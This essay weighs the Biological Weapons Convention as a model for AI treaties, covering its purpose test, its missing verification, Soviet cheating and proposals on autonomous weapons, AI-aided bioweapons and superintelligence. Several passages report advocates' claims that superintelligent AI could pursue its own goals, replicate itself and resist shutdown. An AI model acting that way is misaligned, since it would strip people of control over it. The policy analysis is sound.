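# The Biological Weapons Convention as a model for an AI weapons treaty

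## What the Biological Weapons Convention bans and why states agreed to it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is an international treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and transfer of biological and toxin weapons. Biological weapons are designed to spread disease, and toxin weapons use poisons made by living things, such as snake venom. The treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral agreement to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 189 member states and four more that have signed but not ratified it, though some recent sources give 190 members. Campaigners for treaties on artificial intelligence cite the BWC as a case of rival powers giving up a dangerous technology together, while their critics point out that nobody inspects for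 compliance.

### The prohibition

The convention has fifteen articles, and Article I contains its main prohibitions. Each member promises never, in any circumstances, to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Those purposes include vaccines and other protection against disease. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to spread such agents in war or for any other hostile purpose.

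Whether a member of the treaty may hold a germ or toxin depends on whether the type and amount fit a peaceful purpose, a test that lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The treaty has no list of forbidden germs. For example, doctors inject minute doses of botulinum toxin, a nerve poison produced by a common bacterium, to relax muscles in spasm, and a company that makes enough for that market breaks no rule. A government that produced the same toxin by the kilogram would have far more than medicine could use. Unless it could point to some other peaceful use, it would be in breach, even if it never filled a bomb.

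The criterion has lasted, whereas a list would have gone out of date within a few years. In *The INTENT Framework*, a paper on how to apply the definition, Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue that the criterion already covers gene editing and other techniques that nobody had in 1972. They also point out that an accuser has to show what a stock or a laboratory is for, which is hard to prove. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same equipment, knowledge or software serves both civilian and weapons purposes. For example, a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. The definition also refers to "quantities", which an accuser can measure, but only once someone is inside the building. States also disagree about what the definition covers. Bijl and colleagues recount that after Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of dropping a crop-eating insect from aircraft, Denmark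 and the Netherlands took the view that the convention does not cover insects at all.

The treaty is also vague about defensive work. Members may study dangerous pathogens to protect people against them, but the treaty gives little guidance on when such research becomes weapons work. The course chapter *The Norm against Biological Weapons* contrasts this gap with the concrete limits in nuclear agreements.

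### The other duties, and the missing one

Article II requires members to destroy their biological weapons or convert them to peaceful use. Article III forbids members to give such weapons to anyone, or to help or encourage anyone to make them. Article IV requires each government to take whatever national measures it needs to stop the same activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. A treaty between states does not directly bind companies or lone researchers, so the ban reaches them through these national measures. In return, members undertake in Article X to share equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology as fully as possible. This matters most to countries that feared a weapons ban would become a reason to withhold medical technology.

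The treaty's fifteen articles don't provide for verification, the agreed procedures, such as declarations, inspections and monitoring, by which parties check that others comply. They contain two weaker arrangements instead. Article V commits parties to consult one another when a problem arises. Article VI lets any party take a complaint to the UN Security Council and commits all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. Three of them, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, were the treaty's depositaries, the governments that hold its official documents, and each could block an investigation of itself.

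### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, negotiated after the gas attacks of the First World War, had already banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. But it left states free to develop, make and store them, so a state could lawfully run a large germ warfare programme as a deterrent. Several governments also ratified the Protocol with reservations that kept their right to use such weapons in retaliation. According to UNODA, these reservations reduced it to a promise not to use the weapons first.

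Article I of the BWC bans possessing biological weapons but does not mention using them. Members later agreed at a review conference that the treaty also rules out use, since no one can use a weapon without first possessing it. A ban on possession applies in peacetime, when states build up stocks and other governments might still do something about them, whereas a ban on use applies only once a war has begun. But a ban on possession is much harder to police, because pathogens in a freezer are easier to hide than an epidemic among enemy troops.

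Through the 1950s and most of the 1960s, disarmament negotiators treated chemical and biological weapons as a single subject and made no progress. Britain started the process that led to the convention on 6 August 1968, when it circulated a working paper in Geneva that proposed negotiating on biological weapons first. It presented a draft treaty in July 1969. Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* records Fred Mulley, the minister who tabled it, telling Parliament that the draft would ban production and possession as well as use.

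British officials acknowledged that compliance could not be verified. In October 1969, an official in the disarmament department of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1969) wrote to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who was lobbying Washington on the subject, and answered a critic who had called the lack of verification a fatal defect. He wrote that the working paper had openly said verification was not possible, and that Britain preferred an unverified ban to no ban. Confirming that nobody was doing anything illegal anywhere was "obviously out of the question". He thought it much easier to investigate a charge that particular people were doing a particular thing in a particular place, although he conceded that a guilty state might well have destroyed the evidence before investigators arrived.

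He hoped instead that the prospect of an investigation would deter governments from using germ weapons, and therefore from making them. Under the British draft, a complaint that someone had used germ weapons would go to an impartial scientific inquiry that no one could veto, and the pattern of the outbreak might settle the matter. A government that expected to be exposed after an attack would have less reason to attack, and if it did not expect to use the weapons, it would have less reason to risk being caught making them. This argument holds only for a government that wants the weapons in order to use them openly and that believes the inquiry would happen.

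In the same letter, the official made clear that the treaty was aimed at countries without nuclear weapons. He worried that they might come to see disease as the poor man's bomb once the new Non-Proliferation Treaty had closed the nuclear route. He could not imagine the superpowers using germs on each other, since they had "far more effective ways of committing suicide", but the other countries would not sign unless the superpowers did.

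### What Washington thought it was giving up

Meselson had reached a similar view some years before. In the summer of 1963, while working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, he toured Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland. He recalled in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019) that his guide showed him a seven-storey building with false windows and said it held a fermenter for making anthrax. When Meselson asked why, the guide said biological weapons would save money because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this reasoning was wrong because the United States, already rich and nuclear-armed, had every interest in keeping mass destruction expensive. If it developed a cheap method, it would be doing the research for everyone who could not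 afford nuclear weapons.

He spent the following years raising this with officials, journalists and Congress. In April 1969 he told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, in the hearing *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969), that germ weapons were of little use on a battlefield because symptoms take a day or more to appear. Planners therefore considered them mainly for attacks on large areas. He also wrote papers for Henry Kissinger, a former neighbour at Harvard who was by then President Richard Nixon's national security adviser.

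The administration was also conducting its own review. In a summary prepared for a meeting on 30 October 1969, the staff of the National Security Council made some of the same arguments as Meselson. Biological agents were cheap, and a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but no one could confine the effects or predict them reliably. Stocks decayed and needed constant replacement. The agents were nearly useless for retaliation, because the victim would have to notice the attack, identify the attacker and then wait days more for its own agents to take effect. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, they would add little to the destruction caused by nuclear weapons. The staff concluded that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility" and that the political damage from keeping a full capability would be unacceptable. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs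 of Staff, the heads of the armed services, favoured research for defence only.

That exception is somewhat at odds with Meselson's recollection that nobody in uniform wanted the weapons. He says the Air Force could not calculate how many planes a mission would need, the Army feared for its own soldiers, and the Navy wanted clean ships. Perhaps the services did not want to buy the weapons but the Chiefs still disliked giving up an option. Either way, the resistance was weak. As a sign of this, Meselson notes that an officer who specialised in chemical and biological weapons could rarely hope to rise above colonel.

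On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, confine its research to defence and dispose of its stocks. The Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) gives as the reason the weapons' "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Nixon also backed the aims of the British draft. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), a confidential order issued the same day, still allowed American scientists to study the offensive side of biological agents as far as they needed to in order to design defences.

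The announcement had left out toxins, which are poisons, not living organisms. When a reporter asked about them at the press briefing, Kissinger had to ask what they were. One of the options then presented to Nixon was to renounce toxins from bacteria or snakes but keep the right to use identical ones made synthetically. Meselson wrote a paper against it, borrowing a line from a *Washington Post* editorial that asked how a president could renounce typhoid "only to embrace Botulism". Nixon renounced toxins however they were made. According to Meselson, who told this story half a century later, Kissinger credited the paper. Meselson probably made the most difference on toxins, because nearly the whole government already agreed with him on germs. Article I of the treaty likewise covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production".

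### Agreement without inspectors

The Soviet Union, which later broke the treaty in secret on a very large scale, at first opposed any separate deal on biological weapons. In March 1971 it reversed itself and submitted a draft with its allies, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* on doc.surf. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts. These left out two parts of the British plan, the explicit ban on use and the inquiry into alleged attacks that no one could veto. Britain at first refused to sponsor the result and pressed for changes, according to newspaper headlines in CBW Events' document catalogue, *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. It had joined the sponsors by the end of September, when the talks closed. States signed the treaty in London, Moscow and Washington in April 1972, and it entered into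 force three years later with more than forty members.

The United States accepted a ban it could not check because it did not believe undetected cheating could do it enough harm to make inspections worth fighting for. None of the American papers from 1969 contains a worked-out case against inspections, but this reasoning follows from what they do contain. The United States had already decided to give up the weapons whatever other countries did, so the treaty required almost nothing new of it. If the Soviet Union cheated, it would gain a weapon that American planners thought unreliable and, next to nuclear arms, superfluous.

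The same officials reviewed chemical weapons at the same time as biological weapons but reached a different conclusion. Nerve gas acts within seconds, and even the threat of it forces troops into masks and heavy suits that slow them down, so an army that faces gas and has none fights at a disadvantage. Nixon renounced only the first use of chemical weapons and kept a stockpile for retaliation. Meselson himself thought the United States needed one until it could be fairly sure that the Soviet Union would disarm as well. The 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons included compulsory inspections.

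Nixon offered a different safeguard for biological weapons. He said that renouncing them would not leave the United States open to surprise, because American intelligence agencies would keep watching what other countries did. Less than a month earlier, his National Security Council staff had described intelligence on biological weapons as "necessarily very limited".

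## What an AI version of the ban would prohibit

Campaigners for AI treaties argue that mistrust between the United States and China need not prevent an agreement on AI, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the BWC in the middle of the Cold War. They also argue that governments can act before the worst AI systems exist, since the treaty banned a whole class of weapons, including kinds that nobody had yet invented. And they point out that scientists who understood the technology spoke out against it, as many AI researchers do now. The scientists' role is easy to exaggerate, since nearly all of Nixon's government already agreed with them about biological weapons, but the history shows that rivals can sign such a ban.

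The advocates disagree about what an AI ban should cover. Some want to ban autonomous weapons, others the use of AI to make biological weapons, and others superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across essentially all cognitive tasks.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, draws the closest parallel with germ warfare in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022). He came to think that the number of weapons an attacker could launch was a larger danger than the one early campaigners emphasized, that a weapon might mistake a child with a toy gun for a soldier. Nobody has to steer each weapon, so an attacker can launch far more of them than it has people to control. In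 large numbers, small ones would be weapons of mass destruction that almost any government or armed group could afford. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person with three grams of explosive, and Russell estimates that a shipping container could hold a million of them.

Meselson had objected to anthrax on much the same grounds, and Russell makes the connection himself. He recalls that in 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that germ weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread. Nixon later accepted that they would make the United States less safe, and Russell hopes the American and British governments will see that they have already accepted his argument once. When he presented the argument to diplomats in Geneva in 2015, the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted, but the Americans and British were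 not. He suspects that the two countries wanted to keep their military lead. Their delegations generally argue that automated targeting is more precise and so spares civilians.

Russell would exempt remotely piloted drones from a ban, because a human controls them, and missile defences, because they do not target people. In late 2019 he met advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons at the Boston home of Max Tegmark, the physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty. They discussed a compromise that would set a minimum weight and explosive charge for autonomous weapons, banning small antipersonnel weapons but allowing autonomous tanks and submarines. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell thought the compromise was better than nothing but still preferred a total ban, partly because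 he believes that the moral simplicity of the biological and chemical bans helped them to work.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 members. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to start them at a review conference in Geneva that November. By the middle of the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one.

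*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night of the UN talks, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. The members gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Tegmark complained that states had settled for talking about the problem for a fourteenth year.

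The United States' share of the blame is less clear. Løvold, of the pro-treaty advocacy group Lex International, says both countries whittled down the text during the week, and activists told ABC News the same. But the specific objections in his account of the last night all came from Russia. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

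The two superpowers submitted identical drafts of the BWC in 1971, and most other countries followed. In 2026, by contrast, most countries wanted a treaty on AI weapons but the strongest military powers did not. The majority could pursue one in another forum. Russell points out that the UN General Assembly does not need unanimity, and that the movement to ban landmines produced its treaty outside the UN. But the BWC is attractive as a precedent because it was an agreement between rivals, and a treaty without Russia and the United States would not be one.

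### Biological weapons made with AI

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke by video link and asked governments to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). He was worried about terrorists who might build such weapons with a model's help, and about models that their developers can no longer control. He also wanted states to work out how to verify what models can do and to agree on common standards for testing them (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

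Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". The day before, President Donald Trump had said the United States would reject efforts to control the technology. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, by contrast, promised to make AI safety central to the G20 when Britain chairs it in 2027.

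Kratsios's objection does not quite apply to Amodei's narrowest request, because the BWC already bans biological weapons. A government that grows a pathogen for use in war breaks the treaty whether the design came from an AI system or a textbook.

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, had drawn a similar conclusion before Amodei spoke. In an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis, he wrote that "AI is not a weapon". He argued that it can improve existing weapons and may create new ones, but that for now governments should deal with this by amending the treaties they have. He wrote the essay after American researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*, which prompted calls for a new agreement.

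Lewis saw two forms an agreement might take. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia could promise not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons, but he thought none of them was interested. Or states could agree on performance thresholds, like those for range and payload that the Missile Technology Control Regime uses to limit missile exports. He did not think anyone understood AI well enough to choose thresholds that would last. He also doubted that AI changes much about germ warfare, since the weapons are easy to make but hard to use and may infect the attacker. This argument is more convincing for governments than for the terrorists Amodei has in mind, some of whom may not care whether they fall ill. A model could also make up for the expertise they lack.

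Lewis is right that the weapon needs no new ban, but there is a gap in the rules for companies whose models might help someone make it. The BWC leaves national governments to regulate these companies and does not specify what an AI developer must test for or refuse to answer. Governments could fill this gap through the BWC or a separate treaty. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* recommends doing both, by adding verification to the BWC and adopting binding AI agreements that also cover biological threats.

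### Superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants to ban superintelligent AI itself, not just certain uses of it. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti argues that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, so a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives no matter who built it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes the same case in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). He writes that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, replicate itself or resist being shut down, and he expects superintelligent AI to be able to do all three.

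Neither Miotti nor Browne mentions the BWC. Their comparisons are nuclear, and Miotti borrows the nuclear slogan "trust but verify". He thinks inspectors could check compliance because advanced AI, like a nuclear bomb, depends on a large industrial base. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, and satellites can photograph the data centres. Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home while it seeks a treaty, and Browne wants Britain to go first and then recruit others. Neither notes that Nixon also renounced biological weapons before there was a treaty to sign.

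The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the BWC. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the UN in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. Its examples include weapons that kill without meaningful human control, systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, and systems that copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation. Superintelligence itself is not among the examples, and the organisers do not insist on any particular red line.

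The call's organisers cite the BWC and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only as evidence that Cold War enemies could cooperate. For enforcement, they propose a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. When they presented the call on an online forum, a reader objected that the BWC was a poor example because it has no inspections. One of the organisers replied that this was why the call includes a demand for verification. Aaron Scher presented another treaty proposal in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He also lists the biological and chemical weapons conventions as precedents, but warns his audience not to conclude that such a plan would be routine.

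The most literal copy of the BWC is a draft Cyberweapons and AI Convention, which a group of academics wrote to accompany a proposed universal peace treaty. Like the BWC, it has fifteen articles. Its main article applies the BWC's promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" to cyberweapons and to "AGI or artificial superintelligence weapons". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks. The draft keeps the BWC's verbs but omits its test of peaceful purpose from this promise, so a government could not tell from it when a superintelligent system counts as a weapon.

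### Article I rewritten for AI

Suppose a treaty restored the peaceful-purposes test and applied it to software instead of germs. Each member would promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep AI systems of types and in quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes.

The general purpose criterion would distinguish between uses of software that recognises people in camera images. It would let a rescue team use the software to find earthquake survivors but forbid its use in a drone to find people to kill. The criterion may forbid too much, because armies also use image recognition for reconnaissance and missile defence, and it is doubtful whether those count as peaceful. To allow them, as Russell would, a treaty would have to name a narrower forbidden purpose, such as choosing and attacking people without further human action. Even then, a drone that waits for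 an operator's approval may differ from one that does not by a single setting, which its owner can change after an inspector has left.

A protein-design model proposes molecules that should have a particular shape or function, often for medicines, but someone could also use it to design a toxin. The BWC already bans making that toxin as a weapon, so the rewritten article would add nothing there. It would not ban the model either, because a drug company has an obvious peaceful use for it. The model would remain legal, though governments could still decide who may use the strongest models and which requests a developer must refuse.

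A general model of superhuman ability would easily pass a test of purpose. Its developer could point, perhaps sincerely, to cancer research, cheaper energy or other peaceful uses. Miotti and Browne would ban it anyway, because they think the system itself is dangerous, whatever its owner wants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, rules out developing it "by any means". Such a ban cannot rest on a test of purpose, so the treaty has to limit either what a system can do or how much computing power goes into it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft that Miotti helped to write, takes the second approach. Its main provision is a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of calculations used to train an AI system.

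These proposals also differ from the BWC in how long they would last. Members of the BWC give up biological weapons permanently, while the statement that Browne signed in 2025 calls for a ban on superintelligence only until scientists agree that it is safe to develop and the public consents.

A fixed limit also shares a weakness with lists, because something dangerous can fall outside it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has lists of controlled substances as well as a purpose test, and *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* describes how the makers of the Novichok nerve agents designed them to avoid matching the listed compounds. An AI developer might stay under a compute threshold without trying to evade it. Miotti himself expects better algorithms and chips to reduce the resources needed for superintelligence, so a limit strict enough today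 could be too loose within a few years.

A limit on abilities might last longer, but it is hard to define. In the forum discussion of the red lines, one critic objected that a ban on self-replicating systems could cover evolutionary algorithms, an old technique in which candidate solutions copy themselves with small changes. A rule requiring that people can always shut a system down could cover controllers built to run without stopping. Another participant answered that anyone can stop these systems by cutting the power, and that copying inside a contained experiment is nothing like a program spreading from machine to machine.

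The same discussion raised a harder problem with a rule that a system may not improve itself without human authorisation. AI companies already use AI to write code and help with training, and a company could comply by having an employee approve whatever the system suggests. The participant who raised this wondered whether it would be better to measure how well AI agents perform long real-world tasks, such as running a small business, and to set the limit at some score. That might work as a limit, but it would not define an AI weapon, because a system that runs a business superbly is not obviously a weapon. Lewis had made a similar point.

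### Stockpiling and destroying a file

The BWC's term "quantities" also fits AI badly. A trained model is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost, and the copy works as well as the original. A company may be running ten thousand copies as ordinary business, while a thief with the right hardware needs only one stolen copy to use everything the model can do. A laboratory can similarly grow a large stock of germs from a single vial, but someone still has to grow and spread them, and stocks decay, whereas a model file keeps indefinitely.

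A requirement to destroy existing weapons fits AI even worse. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Inspectors can weigh a chemical before it is burned, but a government that deletes a model proves only that one copy is gone. It could also scrap a fleet of autonomous drones in front of inspectors and keep the software for the next fleet. If a developer has published a model, people around the world may hold copies that no government can recall, and a ban on transfer like the one in Article III comes too late. If RUSI's guest author Browne is right that a superintelligent system could replicate itself, there might also be copies that no human made.

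Copying a model's file does not copy the chips needed to run it, and training one of the most advanced models takes a very large number of chips. Miotti's plan relies on this. He wants governments to monitor the chip supply and data centres so that they can stop a superintelligent model before anyone trains it and creates a file that can be copied.

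## How a ban without inspections fared

The Soviet Union was already breaking the BWC when the treaty took effect in 1975. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that the Soviet Union decided to build a large programme around the time Nixon ended the American one. Soviet planners wanted to exploit genetic engineering and other new techniques, and they had to do so in secret because their government had signed the treaty.

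### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. These worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, writes in *Biohazard* that its main job was to turn the most dangerous known viruses, toxins and bacteria into weapons. Drug-making was a good disguise because it gave Biopreparat an obvious use for fermenters and for people who can grow bacteria. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Defence Ministry's part of the programme was larger and more important, and outsiders still know little about it.

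The programme came closest to exposure in the spring of 1979, when people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the outbreak to a mistake at a military anthrax plant. Someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines ran for several hours while spores drifted over a nearby ceramics factory and the surrounding district. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and one article claimed as many as a thousand. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

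Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. This was a clever lie, since people can catch anthrax from infected livestock. Even Meselson, the biologist who had lobbied Nixon's government, found the story plausible for years. Doctors could have disproved it by showing that the victims had inhaled the spores, which rarely happens in nature, but the Soviet government held the bodies and the records.

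In March 1980 the United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation, as the treaty's consultation article allows, and the Soviet Union again blamed contaminated meat. The United States could then have complained to the Security Council but never did, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed an investigation. The British official who defended an unverified ban in 1969 had counted on investigations of specific charges, but the final treaty had dropped the inquiry he had in mind. That inquiry would not have applied here anyway, because it covered only the use of germ weapons and this was an accident at a factory.

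Defectors exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue from the autopsies, and it showed that the victims had breathed the spores in. The team also mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant, and animals had died in villages farther along that line. The team published the map in 1994, fifteen years after the deaths.

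Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive research in April 1992, but the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* cites historians who concluded that the order was "not obeyed". NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty about how much of the inherited Soviet capability Russia has dismantled.

### Yearly reports and the visits of the 1990s

BWC members began trying to repair the treaty before they knew the extent of the Soviet programme. In 1986 they agreed on confidence-building measures, yearly reports in which each government describes its high-security laboratories, biodefence research, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws and any past weapons programme. No one checks the reports. The Soviet Union submitted reports from the first round in 1987 but left out Biopreparat's weapons work.

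For decades, fewer than half the members filed reports in any given year. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives 106 reports for 2023 and 113 for 2024, out of what are now 189 members. It adds that the reports are widely thought to contain too little detail for judging compliance. Asking for more detail might help, but might also lead some governments to stop filing. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a study of the scheme, finds that the scheme has made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. Preparing a careful report does at least require a ministry to find out what its country's laboratories are doing.

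Visits gave governments more evidence. In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that toured American sites. His superiors had always told him that the United States was secretly continuing its programme, and he had believed them. He found no sign of it, and he defected within a year. Neither country had been able to check the other's compliance, and Soviet scientists who assumed that the United States was cheating had a reason to continue their work.

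In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed that they could visit one another's non-military biological sites, with reciprocal visits to military sites to follow. American and British teams went to former Biopreparat facilities in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants owned by drug companies. Russia then insisted on strict reciprocity and would not open its military laboratories on terms the other two accepted, and the visits tapered off in the mid-1990s. The arrangement depended on Russia's continuing consent, so Russia was able to keep the Sverdlovsk plant and the army's other laboratories closed, although these were the sites that worried the others most.

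### The protocol that failed in 2001

Iraq's biological weapons programme alarmed governments during the 1991 Gulf War and gave them another reason to consider inspections. That year, BWC members set up an expert group, known as VEREX, to assess possible verification measures on scientific grounds. The group reported on 21 measures in September 1993, according to *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022). These ranged from satellite surveillance and declarations to interviews, sampling and medical examinations inside a facility. The experts concluded that combinations of measures would strengthen the treaty, although some of the technology was not yet good enough.

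Members then created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol, and it held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Negotiators put disputed wording in square brackets, and Revill and colleagues counted 1,222 opening brackets in the last version of the working draft. In 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, offered a cleaner compromise text.

Tóth's text would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new international organisation would have sent staff on short, pre-announced visits to randomly chosen declared sites, where the host would have kept considerable control over what they saw. The organisation could also have followed up on declarations that seemed incomplete. If one member accused another of a breach, its executive council could have sent investigators to the suspected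 facility or the scene of an alleged attack.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not accept the text. Washington argued mainly that the text would not work, because much of the equipment is dual-use and a government that wanted to cheat could do so at an undeclared site. American officials also worried that visitors would learn where the country's biodefence was weak, and drug and biotechnology companies feared the theft of commercial secrets. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector whom Revill and colleagues quote, thought that chemical companies had accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" over their role in chemical weapons, which drug companies did not feel.

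Supporters replied that the protocol would have made cheating riskier and more expensive, though nobody expected it to catch every violation. A government would have had to keep its weapons work away from its declared sites or clean up before each visit. On secrecy, they pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a company can cover equipment and withhold unrelated papers during an inspection. They also noted that the American objections were hard to satisfy together, because inspections tough enough to catch a determined cheat would have exposed more secrets, and the protections that companies had asked for had weakened the text.

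Iraq provided evidence for both sides. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers there than Tóth's text would have given anyone, yet Iraq denied having an offensive programme until 1995. This supports the American doubts about occasional visits to declared sites. But the inspectors eventually got Iraq to admit to the programme, by comparing what it told them with its imports of material for growing bacteria. The protocol would have done less than the inspections in Iraq, but much more than the yearly reports.

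The worry about biodefence secrets looked different six weeks later, when *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercially available parts and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet. Officials called the work defensive, and they may have been right, since the treaty is vague on the point. But the United States would probably have demanded an explanation if another country had done the same. The plant also supported the American case in one respect, by showing how easily a government could build one unnoticed.

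The American rejection ended the talks, but other countries had also been obstacles. China, Iran, Pakistan and four others had said in May 2001 that they wanted to go back to the old draft, and other major powers privately shared some of the American concerns. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025) notes that some delegations wanted to continue without the United States, but the group could act only by consensus.

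### A new working group and an offer of AI

Members did not seriously take up verification again until December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. Its mandate covers seven subjects, including verification, scientific developments and help for poorer countries. The group can consider legally binding measures, and it too works by consensus.

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". The announcement was a change of tone after more than two decades of American reluctance about verification, but the White House published no plan.

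American officials explained the offer at a lunchtime event in Geneva that December. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the arms control blog The Trench, reports that Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested using AI to help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI. When someone from an NGO asked how to make such a system reliable and keep people's trust in it, the speakers avoided the question.

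*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) found both enthusiasm and strong scepticism among specialists about using AI to verify the treaty, but nobody who thought AI could do so alone. AI could search scientific papers and other public sources for signs of a hidden programme, but it would be worse at telling a vaccine project from a weapons project. In the Soviet case, AI might have flagged that Biopreparat employed a great many scientists for the amount of medicine it produced. Someone would still have had to get inside to find out why, and the treaty gives no one that right. Fluegel advised treating Trump's speech as a political opening and worrying less about its technical content.

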